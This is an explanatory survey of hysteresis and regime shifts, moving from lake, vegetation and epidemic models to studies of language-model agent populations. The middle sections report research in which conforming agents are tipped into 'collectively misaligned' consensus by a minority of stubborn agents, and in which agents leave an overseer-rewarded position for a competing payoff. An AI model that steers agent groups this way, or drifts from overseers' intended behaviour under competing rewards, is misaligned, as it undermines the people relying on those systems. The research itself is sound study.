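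Hillebrand's team also concluded that policy should not rest on safe limits that nobody can locate. Researchers who study regime shifts replied that managers who know a threshold may exist have reason to be cautious, even if they don't know where it is. They also pointed to individual cases with good evidence. The Regime Shifts Database, an online catalogue, collects such cases. But a catalogue like this cannot show how common regime shifts are, because it leaves out lakes and forests that changed gradually. Davidson and colleagues cite a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water, which found that very few met the criteria for a true one.

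Longer records have not ended the disagreement. *Special feature*, the synthesis of a 2021 collection of papers on long ecological records, cites several past reorganisations of ecosystems in reply to Hillebrand's team. But these followed changes in outside conditions, so they need not involve a second stable state. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* (2022) attributes the split partly to scientists working at different scales and with different methods. This seems right, since one patch can change abruptly while the region around it changes gradually.

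### How space can smooth out a jump

The lake equation treats the water as well mixed, but parts of a grassland or reef can be in different states a few metres apart. *Predicting catastrophic shifts* (Weissmann and Shnerb, 2015) models vegetation under stress from drought or grazing. With its constants, a uniform landscape loses its plants when the stress passes 250, and bare ground recovers only when the stress falls to zero.

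The result changes when plants can spread to neighbouring ground, because the boundary between vegetation and bare soil can then move. The vegetation advances at stress levels below 222, and the bare soil advances at levels above it. At 222, the *Maxwell point*, the boundary stands still. Small patches tend to shrink, but at a stress of 230 a disturbance that opens a large enough bare patch starts a spreading collapse, even though the vegetation is still stable against small shocks. Below 222, a large enough patch of plants spreads in the same way. In a big landscape with frequent disturbances, collapse and recovery therefore both happen near 222 and most of the hysteresis disappears, but it remains where large patches rarely form.

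Because the boundary takes time to cross the landscape, total plant cover declines gradually even though each spot changes abruptly. Uneven ground smooths the decline further. Fernández and Fort simulated a harvested population on a grid where some cells could support more growth than others in *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model* (2009). As harvesting increased, average biomass had already fallen by almost half when the differences in biomass between cells peaked. Movement between cells narrowed the gap between the harvesting levels at which the population collapsed and recovered, but made the collapse steeper.

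Weissmann and Shnerb propose a test that uses this spatial detail. In their simulations with two stable states, large patches of vegetation tended to grow and small ones to shrink. The opposite happened in simulations where vegetation died out gradually and reversibly. The test would need only two maps of the same area from different dates, making it far cheaper than a controlled experiment. They also cite cases in which desertified land recovered after grazing stopped, so at least some of these changes are probably reversible.

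### Tests for a claim of hysteresis

Anyone who claims that a system has hysteresis should be able to show the following:

- At the same value of the driver, the system can stay in either of two states. The driver has to be something the state does not alter, such as the inflow to a lake rather than the phosphorus in its water.
- One and the same system collapses at one driver value and recovers at another. Different sites can suggest this but cannot establish it.
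- The gap remains when the driver changes more slowly, and the observations last longer than the slowest part of the system takes to respond, whether that is lake mud, old fish or standing trees.
- No other outside condition changed along with the driver and failed to change back.
- Interrupting the proposed feedback removes one of the states. If people keep fire out of a savanna for decades and the canopy still does not close, something other than fire is keeping it open.
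- The gap exists at the scale of the claim. Hysteresis in a single patch does not establish it for a whole landscape, and a smooth regional average does not rule it out in the patches.

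## Hysteresis measured in populations of language-model agents

Several of these tests are easier to run on AI agents than on lakes, because an experimenter can start identical populations in different states and change one outside condition at a time. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues did this with nine language models in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026).

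In each simulation, typically 50 copies of one model each supported one of two opinions. The program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asked it to choose one of the two opinions. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds and did not see its own previous answer. The other agents were listed under random names in random order, so an answer could depend only on the wording of the two opinions and on how many agents supported each. Most of the 100 pairs of opinions were political, such as "gun control" and "gun rights", but a few were like "coffee" and "tea".

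One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". With Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google, groups that started evenly split always moved towards the first opinion. When 35 to 40 of the 50 agents started with the second, some runs ended near consensus on the first and others on the second. When 45 started with the second, almost every run stayed with the second.

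Other combinations had only one stable state. Gemma groups ended up supporting "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" from every starting point. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, moved towards "gender self-identification" from every starting point.

### Conformity and bias

Let m be the balance of opinion, which runs from −1 when everyone supports the second opinion to +1 when everyone supports the first. De Marzo and colleagues measured P(m), the probability that an agent picks the first opinion when it sees a balance of m. For almost all models and pairs, one formula fitted well:

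P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

The function tanh (hyperbolic tangent) is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and is steepest in the middle. The constant β measures conformity, or how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias towards the first opinion. For example, when β = 1.5 and h = 0.05, an agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 54% of the time. If only 20% of the others support the first opinion, the agent picks it 16% of the time, so positive feedback tends to shrink the minority further.

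Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where β is the inverse of temperature and h is an external magnetic field. Each atom points up or down and responds only to the average direction of all the others. This "mean-field" assumption is a simplification for iron, but it is almost literally true of agents that read a shuffled list of everyone's opinions.

### When both opinions are stable

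If every agent replies once, on average, per unit of time, the balance in a large population changes at the rate

dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m.

In the example, the rate is zero at m = 0.89, −0.15 and −0.82. The first and last are stable states, in which 94% and 9% of the agents support the first opinion. The middle value, which corresponds to 42% support, is the boundary between their basins. A population that starts with 45% support moves towards the 94% state, but one that starts with 40% moves towards the 9% state, even though every agent has a slight bias in favour of the first opinion.

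A stronger bias brings the lower stable state and the boundary together until they meet at a fold. As in the lake model, the curve and the straight line have the same slope there, which gives β(1 − m²) = 1. The fold is therefore at m = −√(1 − 1/β), and putting this into the equation for equilibrium gives the largest bias at which both opinions are stable:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

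where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 1.5 the square root is 0.577 and its artanh is 0.658, so h_c = 0.577 − 0.439 = 0.138. The limit is only 0.047 at β = 1.2, but 0.266 at β = 2. At β = 1 or below, the population has one stable state whatever its bias.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs were in this bistable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, the model behind the paper's ChatGPT figure. These shares depend on which pairs the researchers chose, so they are not estimates of how often agents doing ordinary work would have two stable states.

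To check the boundary, the team picked 20 pairs at random for each model and ran ten simulations of each, starting with 95% of the agents on the side opposed to their bias. Populations inside the predicted region mostly stayed there, and those outside it returned to the opinion they were biased towards. This agreement confirms that the fitted curves are accurate and that the equation works for groups of 50, but it is not independent evidence of bistability, because P(m) determines the group behaviour of agents that have no memory and see everyone's opinion. The empirical finding is that P(m) is often steep enough to produce bistability.

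The S-shape was much the same at three settings of the model's randomness, with five wordings of the prompt, and in groups of 20 to 500 agents. Larger groups tended to have equal or stronger conformity and weaker bias, which would make two stable states more likely. But changing the prompt sometimes moved a pair across the boundary, so bistability depends on the prompt as well as the model and the question.

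### Adding and removing stubborn agents

De Marzo and colleagues then added *stubborn agents*, which never change their opinion whatever the others do. The number of stubborn agents is the driver. In the example population, suppose that they all support the second opinion, and let z be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of regular ones. A regular agent now sees a balance of (m − z)/(1 + z), so the equilibrium condition becomes

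m = tanh[β((m − z)/(1 + z) + h)].

The state in which most agents support the first opinion disappears when β(1 − m²) = 1 + z. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.05, both equations hold at z = 0.140 and m = 0.49, which corresponds to seven stubborn agents for 50 regular ones, or 12% of everyone on the list. Six stubborn agents reduce support for the first opinion among the regular agents from 94% to about 84%, where it stays, while seven eventually reduce it to 8%. When those seven leave, support rises only to 9%.

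How long they have to stay depends on how many there are. Seven are barely enough, so support declines very slowly. By the same equation, ten would have to stay until each regular agent had replied about nine times. If they left before support fell below the boundary at 42%, the population would recover.

The strength of the bias determines what happens when the stubborn agents leave. At β = 1.5, the equation gives these thresholds:

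| Bias h towards the first opinion | Stubborn agents per 100 regular agents at collapse | Stubborn agents per 100 regular agents at recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | below zero |
| 0.10 | 19 | below zero |
| 0.20 | 29 | 15 |
| 0.40 | no sudden collapse | no threshold |

These match the three kinds of lake. When the bias is below 0.138, the collapse persists after the stubborn agents are removed, and recovery needs agents that argue for the other side. Between 0.138 and 0.333 there is hysteresis, but removing the stubborn agents is enough for recovery. Above 0.333, support falls and rises along the same path. De Marzo and colleagues' region of bistability covers only the first range, so a population outside it can still have hysteresis while the stubborn agents are present.

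When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to 50 Gemma agents that supported "gender self-identification", the regular agents switched to the other opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents had gone. For "renewable energy", even 225 stubborn agents, more than four for every regular agent, had no lasting effect. The first result is good evidence of persistence, but the stubborn agents made up 41% of the enlarged group, so it does not show that a small minority is enough. The paper reports separately that fewer than 10% was enough for some pairs.

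To trace the whole loop, the team started with 30 stubborn agents for one opinion, reduced them step by step to zero, added stubborn agents for the other opinion until there were 30, and then reversed the process. Across three such cycles with Gemma and the gender pair, the forward and reverse paths were clearly separate. At the same number of stubborn agents, the regular agents could support either opinion, depending on which one the stubborn agents had previously backed. Across all the models, the numbers of stubborn agents at which populations switched were scattered around the values the equation predicts.

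Lag may account for some of the gap between the two paths. The team waited 50 steps after each change and then averaged over 25. Elsewhere the paper defines a step as one agent's reply. If that definition applies here, each of the 50 agents replied only about once before measurement began, which is too few replies for a population near a fold to settle. If a step was a full round of replies, lag matters much less. Lag cannot explain why some populations stayed switched after the stubborn agents had left, although the runs were finite and chance could have ended those states in longer ones.

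### How far the result carries over

De Marzo and colleagues call a population "misaligned" when it settles on the opinion opposed to its own bias, whether or not that bias reflects human values. A group of agents biased towards tea is misaligned if it settles on coffee. If a model had a harmful bias, the "misaligned" state would be the better one. De Marzo and colleagues warn that a population tipped in this way would depart from human values, but this follows only if the original bias reflects them.

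The agents also had to choose one of two opinions. They could not abstain, propose a compromise or say they were unsure, and the program discarded any other answer. A third option could create further stable states or give agents a way to leave a bad one. The agents gave no reasons for their choices, so none could learn why the others held their views. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. An agent that thinks before answering, or checks a source, might follow the majority less, though the experiment cannot show by how much. Within each of the three model families compared, the larger model usually conformed more, so greater capability alone may not reduce conformity.

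Agents in most real systems read only some of the others' messages. Small samples often misrepresent the majority, which tends to weaken the feedback. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) studied groups of 32 agents in which each agent read a limited number of the others. Fukushima used 31,824 questions put to single agents to predict that a false consensus would become unreachable once agents read fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 on average. The prediction failed, and the correct side won only 28–45% of the time even when three quarters of the agents started with the correct answer.

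The prediction was wrong because it used an average bias across claims, while the wording of each claim gave the model a different bias before it read any messages. The same measurements reproduced the outcomes when each claim was given its own bias. With a second model, a forecast that allowed for these differences was right in 15 of 16 conditions. A value of h measured for one question or prompt may therefore be wrong for another, and a forecast that uses it may be wrong about whether a population has two stable states.

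The influence of stubborn agents also depends on their share of what the other agents read. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a few agents can look like a larger group if they post more often or if a platform promotes them. In the example, the effect depends on about 12% of the visible opinions coming from stubborn agents, however many agents produce them.

### A second measurement of hysteresis

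An agent that remembers its own position may be slower to give it up. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told agents what they currently believed. They placed 30 agents on a network in which a few had many connections and most had few, and presented them with forecasts such as "Tomorrow it will be 45°C in Boston". Undecided agents could adopt the claim and believers could abandon it. The language model supplied the probability of each change, given how many of the agent's neighbours believed the claim.

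The researchers raised the share of permanent believers, stubborn agents that favour the claim, from zero to 40% and then lowered it again. The population adopted an implausible claim only after the share had risen considerably. Every agent then kept believing the claim as the share fell, even when no permanent believers remained.

The measure of hysteresis was the area between the upward and downward paths. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the area was 0.067 for a forecast of 22°C, 0.096 for 35°C and 0.252 for 45°C. With Mistral 7B it was zero for 22°C, because the agents adopted that forecast almost immediately, and 0.248 for 45°C. Agents were harder to convince of an implausible claim, but once they all believed it, they held it as firmly as a plausible one.

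De Marzo and colleagues' rule has no direct counterpart to this widening. Under that rule, a bias against an opinion makes consensus on that opinion easier to undo. Banerjee and Moghaddas used different prompts for adopting and keeping a belief, so an agent's response depended on its current belief as well as on its neighbours.

Their standard prompt probably strengthened the effect, because it described the agent as someone who tends to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers accept" it, unless it is clearly false. Agents described as highly sceptical and independent never adopted the claims, whatever their peers believed. De Marzo and colleagues gave no such instruction, so their study is better evidence that models conform without being asked to. Banerjee and Moghaddas add evidence that hysteresis can occur when agents see only their neighbours, but they tested only two small models, in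 20-step runs with 15 repetitions.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents in both experiments chose opinions and were not rewarded for agreeing. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) rewarded agents for agreeing on a name. In most of its experiments, 24 agents met in random pairs. The two agents simultaneously picked a name from a list of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five meetings but were not told in the prompt that they belonged to a larger group.

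All four models the team tested reached a shared name, and three did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged. When agents could choose only between the names Q and M, single agents without memory showed no significant preference. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, picked M 5,079 times in 10,000. But all 40 Llama groups settled on M, as did 26 of 40 groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

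The bias appeared once agents had a history. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M 85% of the time. After the same history with M and Q swapped, it picked Q only 45% of the time. This kind of bias determines which stable state is easier to overturn, but testing agents one at a time with empty memories does not reveal it.

To measure that, the researchers started with everyone agreed on one name and made some of the agents stubborn supporters of the other. They call these agents a "committed minority". The smallest number that flipped the population within a set time was:

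| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on Q switched to M without any stubborn agents, so agreement on Q was not a stable state for that model. For the other three models, agreement on either name lasted throughout the runs that tested it, so these populations had two stable states under the same conditions. Each threshold rests on ten runs, or three for Llama 3. The runs were also limited in length, to 30 rounds for most of the models, so a smaller minority might have succeeded given more time.

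The stubborn agents stayed until the end of each run, so the experiment did not test whether the new convention would outlast them. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested this with further models and a mathematical version of the same game. They found that a committed minority can often leave once the change is under way, and that the size of minority needed depends on the group's size and on both the old and the new convention. For some pairs of conventions, it is a few per cent in one direction and a majority in the other.

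Critics objected that the original results cannot be distinguished from data leakage, meaning that the models may have learned the game from their training texts. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the team chose a standard game on purpose and that the collective bias and tipping points still need explaining. For hysteresis, the objection mainly affects how far the result generalises. A population that learned its behaviour from training texts can still have two stable states, but it might behave differently in a task that those texts don't describe.

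A game that rewards only agreement also makes stable conventions more likely, because an agent that switches alone loses points whichever name is in use. In games where one answer earns more than another, agents have a reason to leave a bad convention.

### Agents with competing payments

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents choosing between positions with unequal payoffs, using Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model than those in the other experiments. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among positions numbered 0 to 15. One reward rose with the position number to 12g at position 12, then declined. Agents received a control bonus γ only at position 0, which stood for the behaviour an overseer wants. They also earned a small bonus for choosing the same position as their neighbours.

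Qian predicted that the population's average distance from position 0 would change smoothly, in proportion to g/γ and to how widely the agents were spread, and published this prediction and the rules for judging it before the experiment. Qian then ran nine combinations of g and γ eight times each, for 18 rounds per run.

Under the published rules, the result was "cannot answer", because the prediction applied only if the agents stayed spread out, with a variance in position of at least 5.31. They bunched together in all 72 runs, with a median variance of zero and a maximum of 4.85. When the control bonus exceeded the highest reward, all 20 agents were at position 0 in every measured round of every run. When the highest reward exceeded the bonus, they nearly always gathered at or near position 12.

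As in the lake without folds, a sudden change like this can be reversible, for instance if each agent picks the position where it earns the most. The evidence for bistability comes from settings where the control bonus and the top reward were fairly close. With a control bonus of 6 and a top reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the reward peak and one ended near position 0. In each of two other settings, one run in eight also ended near position 0.

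According to the per-run data, the exceptional run in each of the three settings used the same random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random choices. This suggests something in the starting set-up put those populations in the other basin. But when Qian raised the control bonus from 6 to 6.5, which should have made position 0 more attractive, the run with that seed also ended at the reward peak, so chance in the model's replies must matter too. Only 12 rounds of each run counted towards the result, and in the exceptional run at a bonus of 6, some agents were still away from position 0, so that run may not have settled.

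Qian concludes that changing the payments either switches such a population from one stable state to another or has no measurable effect. In a follow-up that Qian calls exploratory, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 brought no improvement, while cutting the top reward from 8.4 to 2.4 put all eight runs at position 0. But these were new runs, and Qian never lowered and then raised the reward for a single population, so the experiment did not test for hysteresis.

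## Absorbing states and states that only last very long

All of these experiments ended after a limited number of rounds, so none could show whether a settled population would stay settled for ever. It may be in an absorbing state, which its own rules give it no way to leave, or in a *metastable state*, which it will eventually leave through a run of unlikely events.

### What makes a state absorbing

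A *Markov chain* is a system that moves at random from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. A state of the chain is absorbing if the probability of staying there at the next step is exactly 1. For example, having no fish is an absorbing state for an isolated lake.

Full agreement can be absorbing too. Suppose 50 agents each hold one of two opinions, and at each step a randomly chosen agent copies another. Once all 50 agree, the other opinion cannot return, because no agent holds it. Assaf and Meerson (2016), in *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations*, describe the same situation in genetics, where a mutation either dies out or spreads to the whole population.

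If a chain has finitely many states and can reach an absorbing state from each of them, it is certain to be absorbed eventually. From each state, the chance of absorption within the next thousand steps is at least some positive number, perhaps only one in a million. The chance of avoiding absorption for k such periods in a row is then at most 0.999999^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

Even a small input from outside removes the absorbing state. If the copying agents answer at random 1% of the time, half of those answers go to the other opinion, so each reply has a 0.5% chance of breaking a full agreement. With 50 agents, this happens about once every four rounds, where a round averages one reply per agent. Similarly, immigration can restore an extinct local population, and mutation can restore a lost gene variant.

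### A contagion that is certain to die out

How long absorption takes is a separate question, and the answer can be absurdly long. Clancy and Tjia (2017), in *Approximating time to extinction for endemic infection models*, study a standard model of a disease that leaves no immunity. Mathematicians have also used it for the spread of rumours. Let I be the number of infected people in a closed population of N, and measure time in average recovery times. Then

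- new infections occur at the rate R0 × I × (1 − I/N), and
- recoveries occur at the rate I.

R0 is the number of people one case infects when nearly everyone else is healthy. With R0 = 2, infections outpace recoveries until half the population is infected, and then the two balance. An equation for the average number of cases therefore predicts that the disease will last forever. But the disease is certain to die out eventually, because zero cases is an absorbing state, and from any other number everyone might recover before infecting anybody else.

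The disease dies out only when the number of cases falls from N/2 to zero, and new infections keep pushing that number back up. When a share y of the population is infected, the next event is 2(1 − y) times as likely to be an infection as a recovery. These unfavourable odds multiply across levels, so their logarithms add up to a barrier. Per person, the barrier is the integral of ln[2(1 − y)] from y = 0 to y = 1/2, which equals ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193. The wait for extinction therefore grows roughly as e^(0.193N).

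The full formula that Clancy and Tjia use for large populations is

T ≈ √(2π/N) × R0/(R0 − 1)² × exp[N(ln R0 − 1 + 1/R0)].

With R0 = 2, the expected wait is about 11,000 recovery times for 50 people and about 120 million for 100. If recovery takes a week, that is about 210 years for the smaller group and 2.3 million for the larger one.

The formula assumes that N is large and that the disease has already settled at its usual level. Clancy and Tjia also give an exact sum for the wait, which comes to about 12,200 recovery times for 50 people, so the formula is about 9% too low. A popular shortcut, which assumes that the number of cases follows a bell curve around its usual level, gives 3.4 million recovery times for 50 people. The bell curve describes everyday fluctuations well, but extinction requires a rare, large one. Anyone who estimates the risk of collapse by extrapolating from ordinary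 fluctuations could make the same mistake.

Two systems with the same average behaviour can also have very different expected times to extinction. In Assaf and Meerson's main example, crowding raises the death rate instead of lowering the birth rate. With matching constants, the average population follows the same equation as the disease with R0 = 2. But the barrier is 0.153 per individual instead of 0.193, and for N = 100 the expected time to extinction is about 1.6 million time units instead of 120 million.

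If R0 is below 1, there is no barrier to extinction, and the disease declines steadily. With R0 = 0.5, doubling a large initial number of cases delays extinction by only about 1.4 recovery times.

### What the system looks like while it waits

The *quasi-stationary distribution* describes a disease that persists for thousands of recovery times. It gives the probability of each number of cases after a long time, given that the disease has not died out. With 50 people and R0 = 2, there are between 14 and 34 cases about 95% of the time.

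The distribution also gives the expected time to extinction. The last step to extinction is always the recovery of a single remaining case, so the extinction rate per recovery time equals the probability that exactly one case remains. For 50 people this probability is about 1 in 12,200, which gives the expected wait of 12,200 recovery times. *Extinction and quasi-stationarity for discrete-time, endemic SIS and SIR models* (2020) calls this average the *intrinsic mean time to extinction*.

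Because the rate stays constant, the expected remaining time does not depend on how long the disease has already lasted. After 10,000 recovery times, it is still another 12,200. About 5% of such populations lose the disease within the first 630 recovery times. How long a state has lasted therefore does not show whether it is permanent or fragile.

Nåsell (2022), in *Approximations of the Quasi-Stationary Distribution of a Logistic SIS Model*, tested how much the absorbing state affects the system before absorption. He compared the disease model with a version in which the last case can never recover, so the disease cannot go extinct. With R0 = 2, the probabilities of each number of cases differed between the two versions by at most 0.00009 for 50 people and 0.000000008 for 100 people. These differences are too small for an observer who sees only a persistent disease to tell which version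 produced it.

Over a very long time, however, the absorbing state matters a great deal. In a closed population of 50, the disease eventually disappears for good. If one infected visitor arrives every 1,000 recovery times, about half of these visits start a new epidemic. A disease-free spell then lasts about 2,000 recovery times, and the disease is present about 85% of the time. The visits hardly change the first few thousand recovery times, but they make extinction temporary.

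These expected waits hold only if conditions stay the same. Assaf and Meerson show that a temporary fall in the birth rate can increase the chance of extinction enormously. When conditions vary slowly, the chance of extinction depends mostly on the lowest barrier in the cycle. For example, if R0 falls from 2 to 1.5, the expected wait for 100 people drops from 120 million recovery times to about 2,000 while R0 stays at 1.5. A calculation based on average conditions can therefore badly overstate how long a state will last.

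### How long a conforming population stays put

The same method applies to the conformity rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to language models. In the example with β = 1.5 and a bias of h = 0.05 towards the first opinion, a population stuck at 9% support for that opinion can leave that state only if random fluctuations raise support to the basin boundary at 42%.

When the balance of opinion is m, a switch to the first opinion happens at a rate proportional to (1 − m)P(m), and a switch away from it at a rate proportional to (1 + m)(1 − P(m)). The logarithm of the second rate divided by the first is 2[artanh m − β(m + h)]. Each switch moves m by 2/N, so the barrier per agent is the integral of

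artanh m − β(m + h)

from m = −0.82 to m = −0.15. This equals 0.058, so the wait contains a factor of e^(0.058N). The factor depends strongly on the bias as well as on the number of agents:

| Bias h towards the first opinion | Barrier per agent | Factor for 50 agents | Factor for 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.115 | 320 | 10²⁵ |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 18 | 3.7 × 10¹² |
| 0.10 | 0.016 | 2.3 | 3,500 |

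For h = 0.05, the large-population approximation converts each factor into an expected wait by multiplying it by about 22 rounds. This gives about 400 rounds for 50 agents and 8 × 10¹³ rounds for 500. An exact sum over every possible number of supporters gives about 430 rounds for 50 agents, so the approximation is reasonable even for so few agents. It is unreliable where the factor is close to 1, as with 50 agents and h = 0.10, because the population barely settles into the state before leaving it.

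If a round takes one second, 50 agents take about seven minutes on average to escape the opinion they are biased against, while 500 agents take more than two million years. This calculation uses the same β and h for both groups. The real gap may be wider, because De Marzo and colleagues' larger groups tended to have weaker bias, which raises the barrier.

Chance can also carry a population away from the opinion that the bias favours, but much more slowly. The barrier on the favoured side is 0.186 per agent, and a group of 50 agents takes about 265,000 rounds to cross it. In the very long run, such a group supports the favoured opinion more than 99% of the time. In a 50-round test that starts on the unfavoured side, however, about nine groups in ten would stay there.

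### Group size in the naming game

Group size also affects which state a population reaches. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a two-word version of the naming game, the name-matching game that Flint Ashery and colleagues used. Agents again remembered their last five meetings and began with empty memories.

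Calling a language model for every choice would have made large groups too expensive to simulate, so the researchers worked out the probability of each word for all 1,365 possible memories and simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. They did this for four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". To check the method, they compared these probabilities with 1,000 answers from the models for each of 64 memories. Four of the 64 differed significantly, about as many as expected by chance. The simulated groups also closely matched groups that used real model calls in the three cases tested.

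In groups of 24, the outcome often differed from what single agents preferred. Interaction strengthened some preferences, created others where single agents had none, and reversed a few. For example, Llama agents with empty memories preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of QwQ and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

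Small groups could settle on either word. As the groups grew, one word, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word, won more often, and above a certain size it won every time the group reached agreement. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" was 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% at four increasing sizes. The size at which chance stopped affecting the outcome ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

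A simplified example shows why. Suppose that first choices are coin flips and that the basin boundary is at 48% support for the strong word. In a group of 24, about 42% of runs start below the boundary. In a group of 10,000, about one run in 30,000 does, because the random scatter around 50% shrinks from about 10 percentage points to half a point while the boundary stays at 48%.

An outcome that is certain from one starting point may still depend on history. Flint and colleagues calculated that, in a very large population, agreement on either word is stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, including all 22 with GPT-4o and Phi-4. In those cases, large groups that start with empty memories always reach the strong word because they start in its basin of attraction. A large group that started in agreement on the weak word would stay there, so testing only groups with empty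 memories would miss this second stable state.

Large Llama groups increasingly failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", and a few small QwQ groups failed with "husband" and "wife". According to the calculation, Llama groups failed with "less" and "more" because neither consensus is stable for Llama.

### Is consensus among language models absorbing?

Flint and colleagues describe full consensus as an absorbing state. Under their equations, this requires an agent whose memory contains only one word to choose that word again with a probability of exactly 1.

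Language models rarely meet this condition. The standard formula for turning a model's scores for possible answers into probabilities never gives exactly zero, although a computer may round a tiny value down to zero. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the model favours the highest score. If the odds against a dissenting answer are 1,000 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are a million to 1 at 0.5, the temperature Flint and colleagues used, so such an answer is very rare but still possible.

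Some settings do reduce the probability of an answer to exactly zero. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its highest-scoring answer. De Marzo and colleagues ran their open models at a temperature of 0.2, with a second setting that keeps only the likeliest options, up to a total probability of 95%. An answer that would otherwise have a 3% chance can then have none. Their fitted formula never reaches zero, but it is a smooth curve through averages, so it cannot establish what happens at the extremes. Because the list in the prompt was randomly ordered, a dissenting answer could also be likely enough to be kept under one ordering but not under another.

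The naming game simulations could not have shown a departure from consensus, because each run stopped once 98% of the latest 3N meetings had ended in a match, where N is the number of agents, or after 1,000 rounds. In a group of 10,000, the 98% threshold allows up to 600 mismatches in 30,000 meetings. A population in which every agent picked the other word nearly 1% of the time could still count as having reached consensus.

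Suppose that an agent in full agreement picks the other word once in a million choices. A group of N agents has N meetings per round and therefore makes 2N choices, so the first dissent comes after about 21,000 rounds in a group of 24 but after only 50 rounds in a group of 10,000. If the consensus is stable, however, the dissenter's next partners bring it back to the shared word. A change of convention then requires many dissents close together, which becomes exponentially less likely as the group grows.

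If the consensus is unstable, a single dissent may be enough to start a change, as a single case can start an epidemic when R0 is 2. The calculation implies that unanimous agreement on "straight" among Llama agents is unstable. The group would keep using the word forever if the probability of dissent were exactly zero, but at one in a million it would eventually switch, probably sooner in a larger group.

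### When the difference matters

Before a collapse, it usually makes no difference whether the failed state is absorbing. Assaf and Meerson show that when a basin boundary separates two states, the average time to leave the first is the average time taken to reach and cross the boundary, so it does not depend on whether the second is absorbing.

After a collapse, the difference between an absorbing state and a very long-lasting one matters if chance could bring the system back within a useful time. A group of 50 agents with a barrier of 0.058 might recover within an afternoon, so waiting could be a reasonable plan. With 500 such agents, recovery is still possible but too unlikely within a useful time to rely on, so anyone responsible for them should treat the state as absorbing.

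For the same reason, adding a little randomness to a large population may not rescue it. Under the fitted rule with β = 1.5 and h = 0.05, an agent that sees everyone else supporting the second opinion still picks the first about 5% of the time. Dissent is common in the group of 500, yet the expected wait is 8 × 10¹³ rounds. Randomness can free a population quickly when dissent tends to spread and the population lacks only a first dissenter.

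A true absorbing state also matters when the system can lose something it cannot produce again. In the naming game with language models, every prompt lists both words, so an agent can always choose the one the group has abandoned. In the older mathematical version, agents keep their own vocabularies and, after a successful exchange, keep only the word they agreed on. A word that every agent has dropped can then return only if someone outside the group supplies it. The same could happen to an idea that has disappeared from agents' memories and from the data used to train their successors.

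## Measuring how large a shock a system can absorb

Those long waits apply when a population faces only the ordinary randomness of its own agents. A single large shock can push the population across the basin boundary at once, so the safety of a stable state also depends on how large a shock it can absorb.

### Speed of recovery and size of shock

Ecologists use "resilience" in two senses that are easy to confuse. *Engineering resilience*, the sense Stuart Pimm used, is how fast a system returns to a stable state after a small disturbance. *Ecological resilience*, Holling's sense, is how large a disturbance a system can absorb without moving to another stable state. Liu and colleagues count more than 70 definitions of resilience in the scientific literature, including these two.

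The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, give a simple model of the Amazon rainforest, in which a large forest adds to its own rainfall. Let C be the share of the land under trees. Above a critical cover,

dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC,

where r is the growth rate and x the death rate. Below the critical cover the growth term vanishes and the trees only die. The forest settles at a cover of 1 − x/r, and after a small loss of trees the gap closes at the rate r − x. Neither quantity depends on the critical cover.

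Suppose one forest has r = 1 and x = 0.2 per decade and a critical cover of 70%. In a second forest, both rates are one fifth as large, but the critical cover is only 20%. Both forests settle at 80% cover. The first recovers half of a small loss in about 9 years, while the second takes about 43. But the first disappears if a fire clears more than 10% of the land, while the second can recover from a fire that clears almost 60%.

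A drier climate raises the critical cover in this model, so the forest can lose most of its ecological resilience while its engineering resilience stays the same.

### Basin stability

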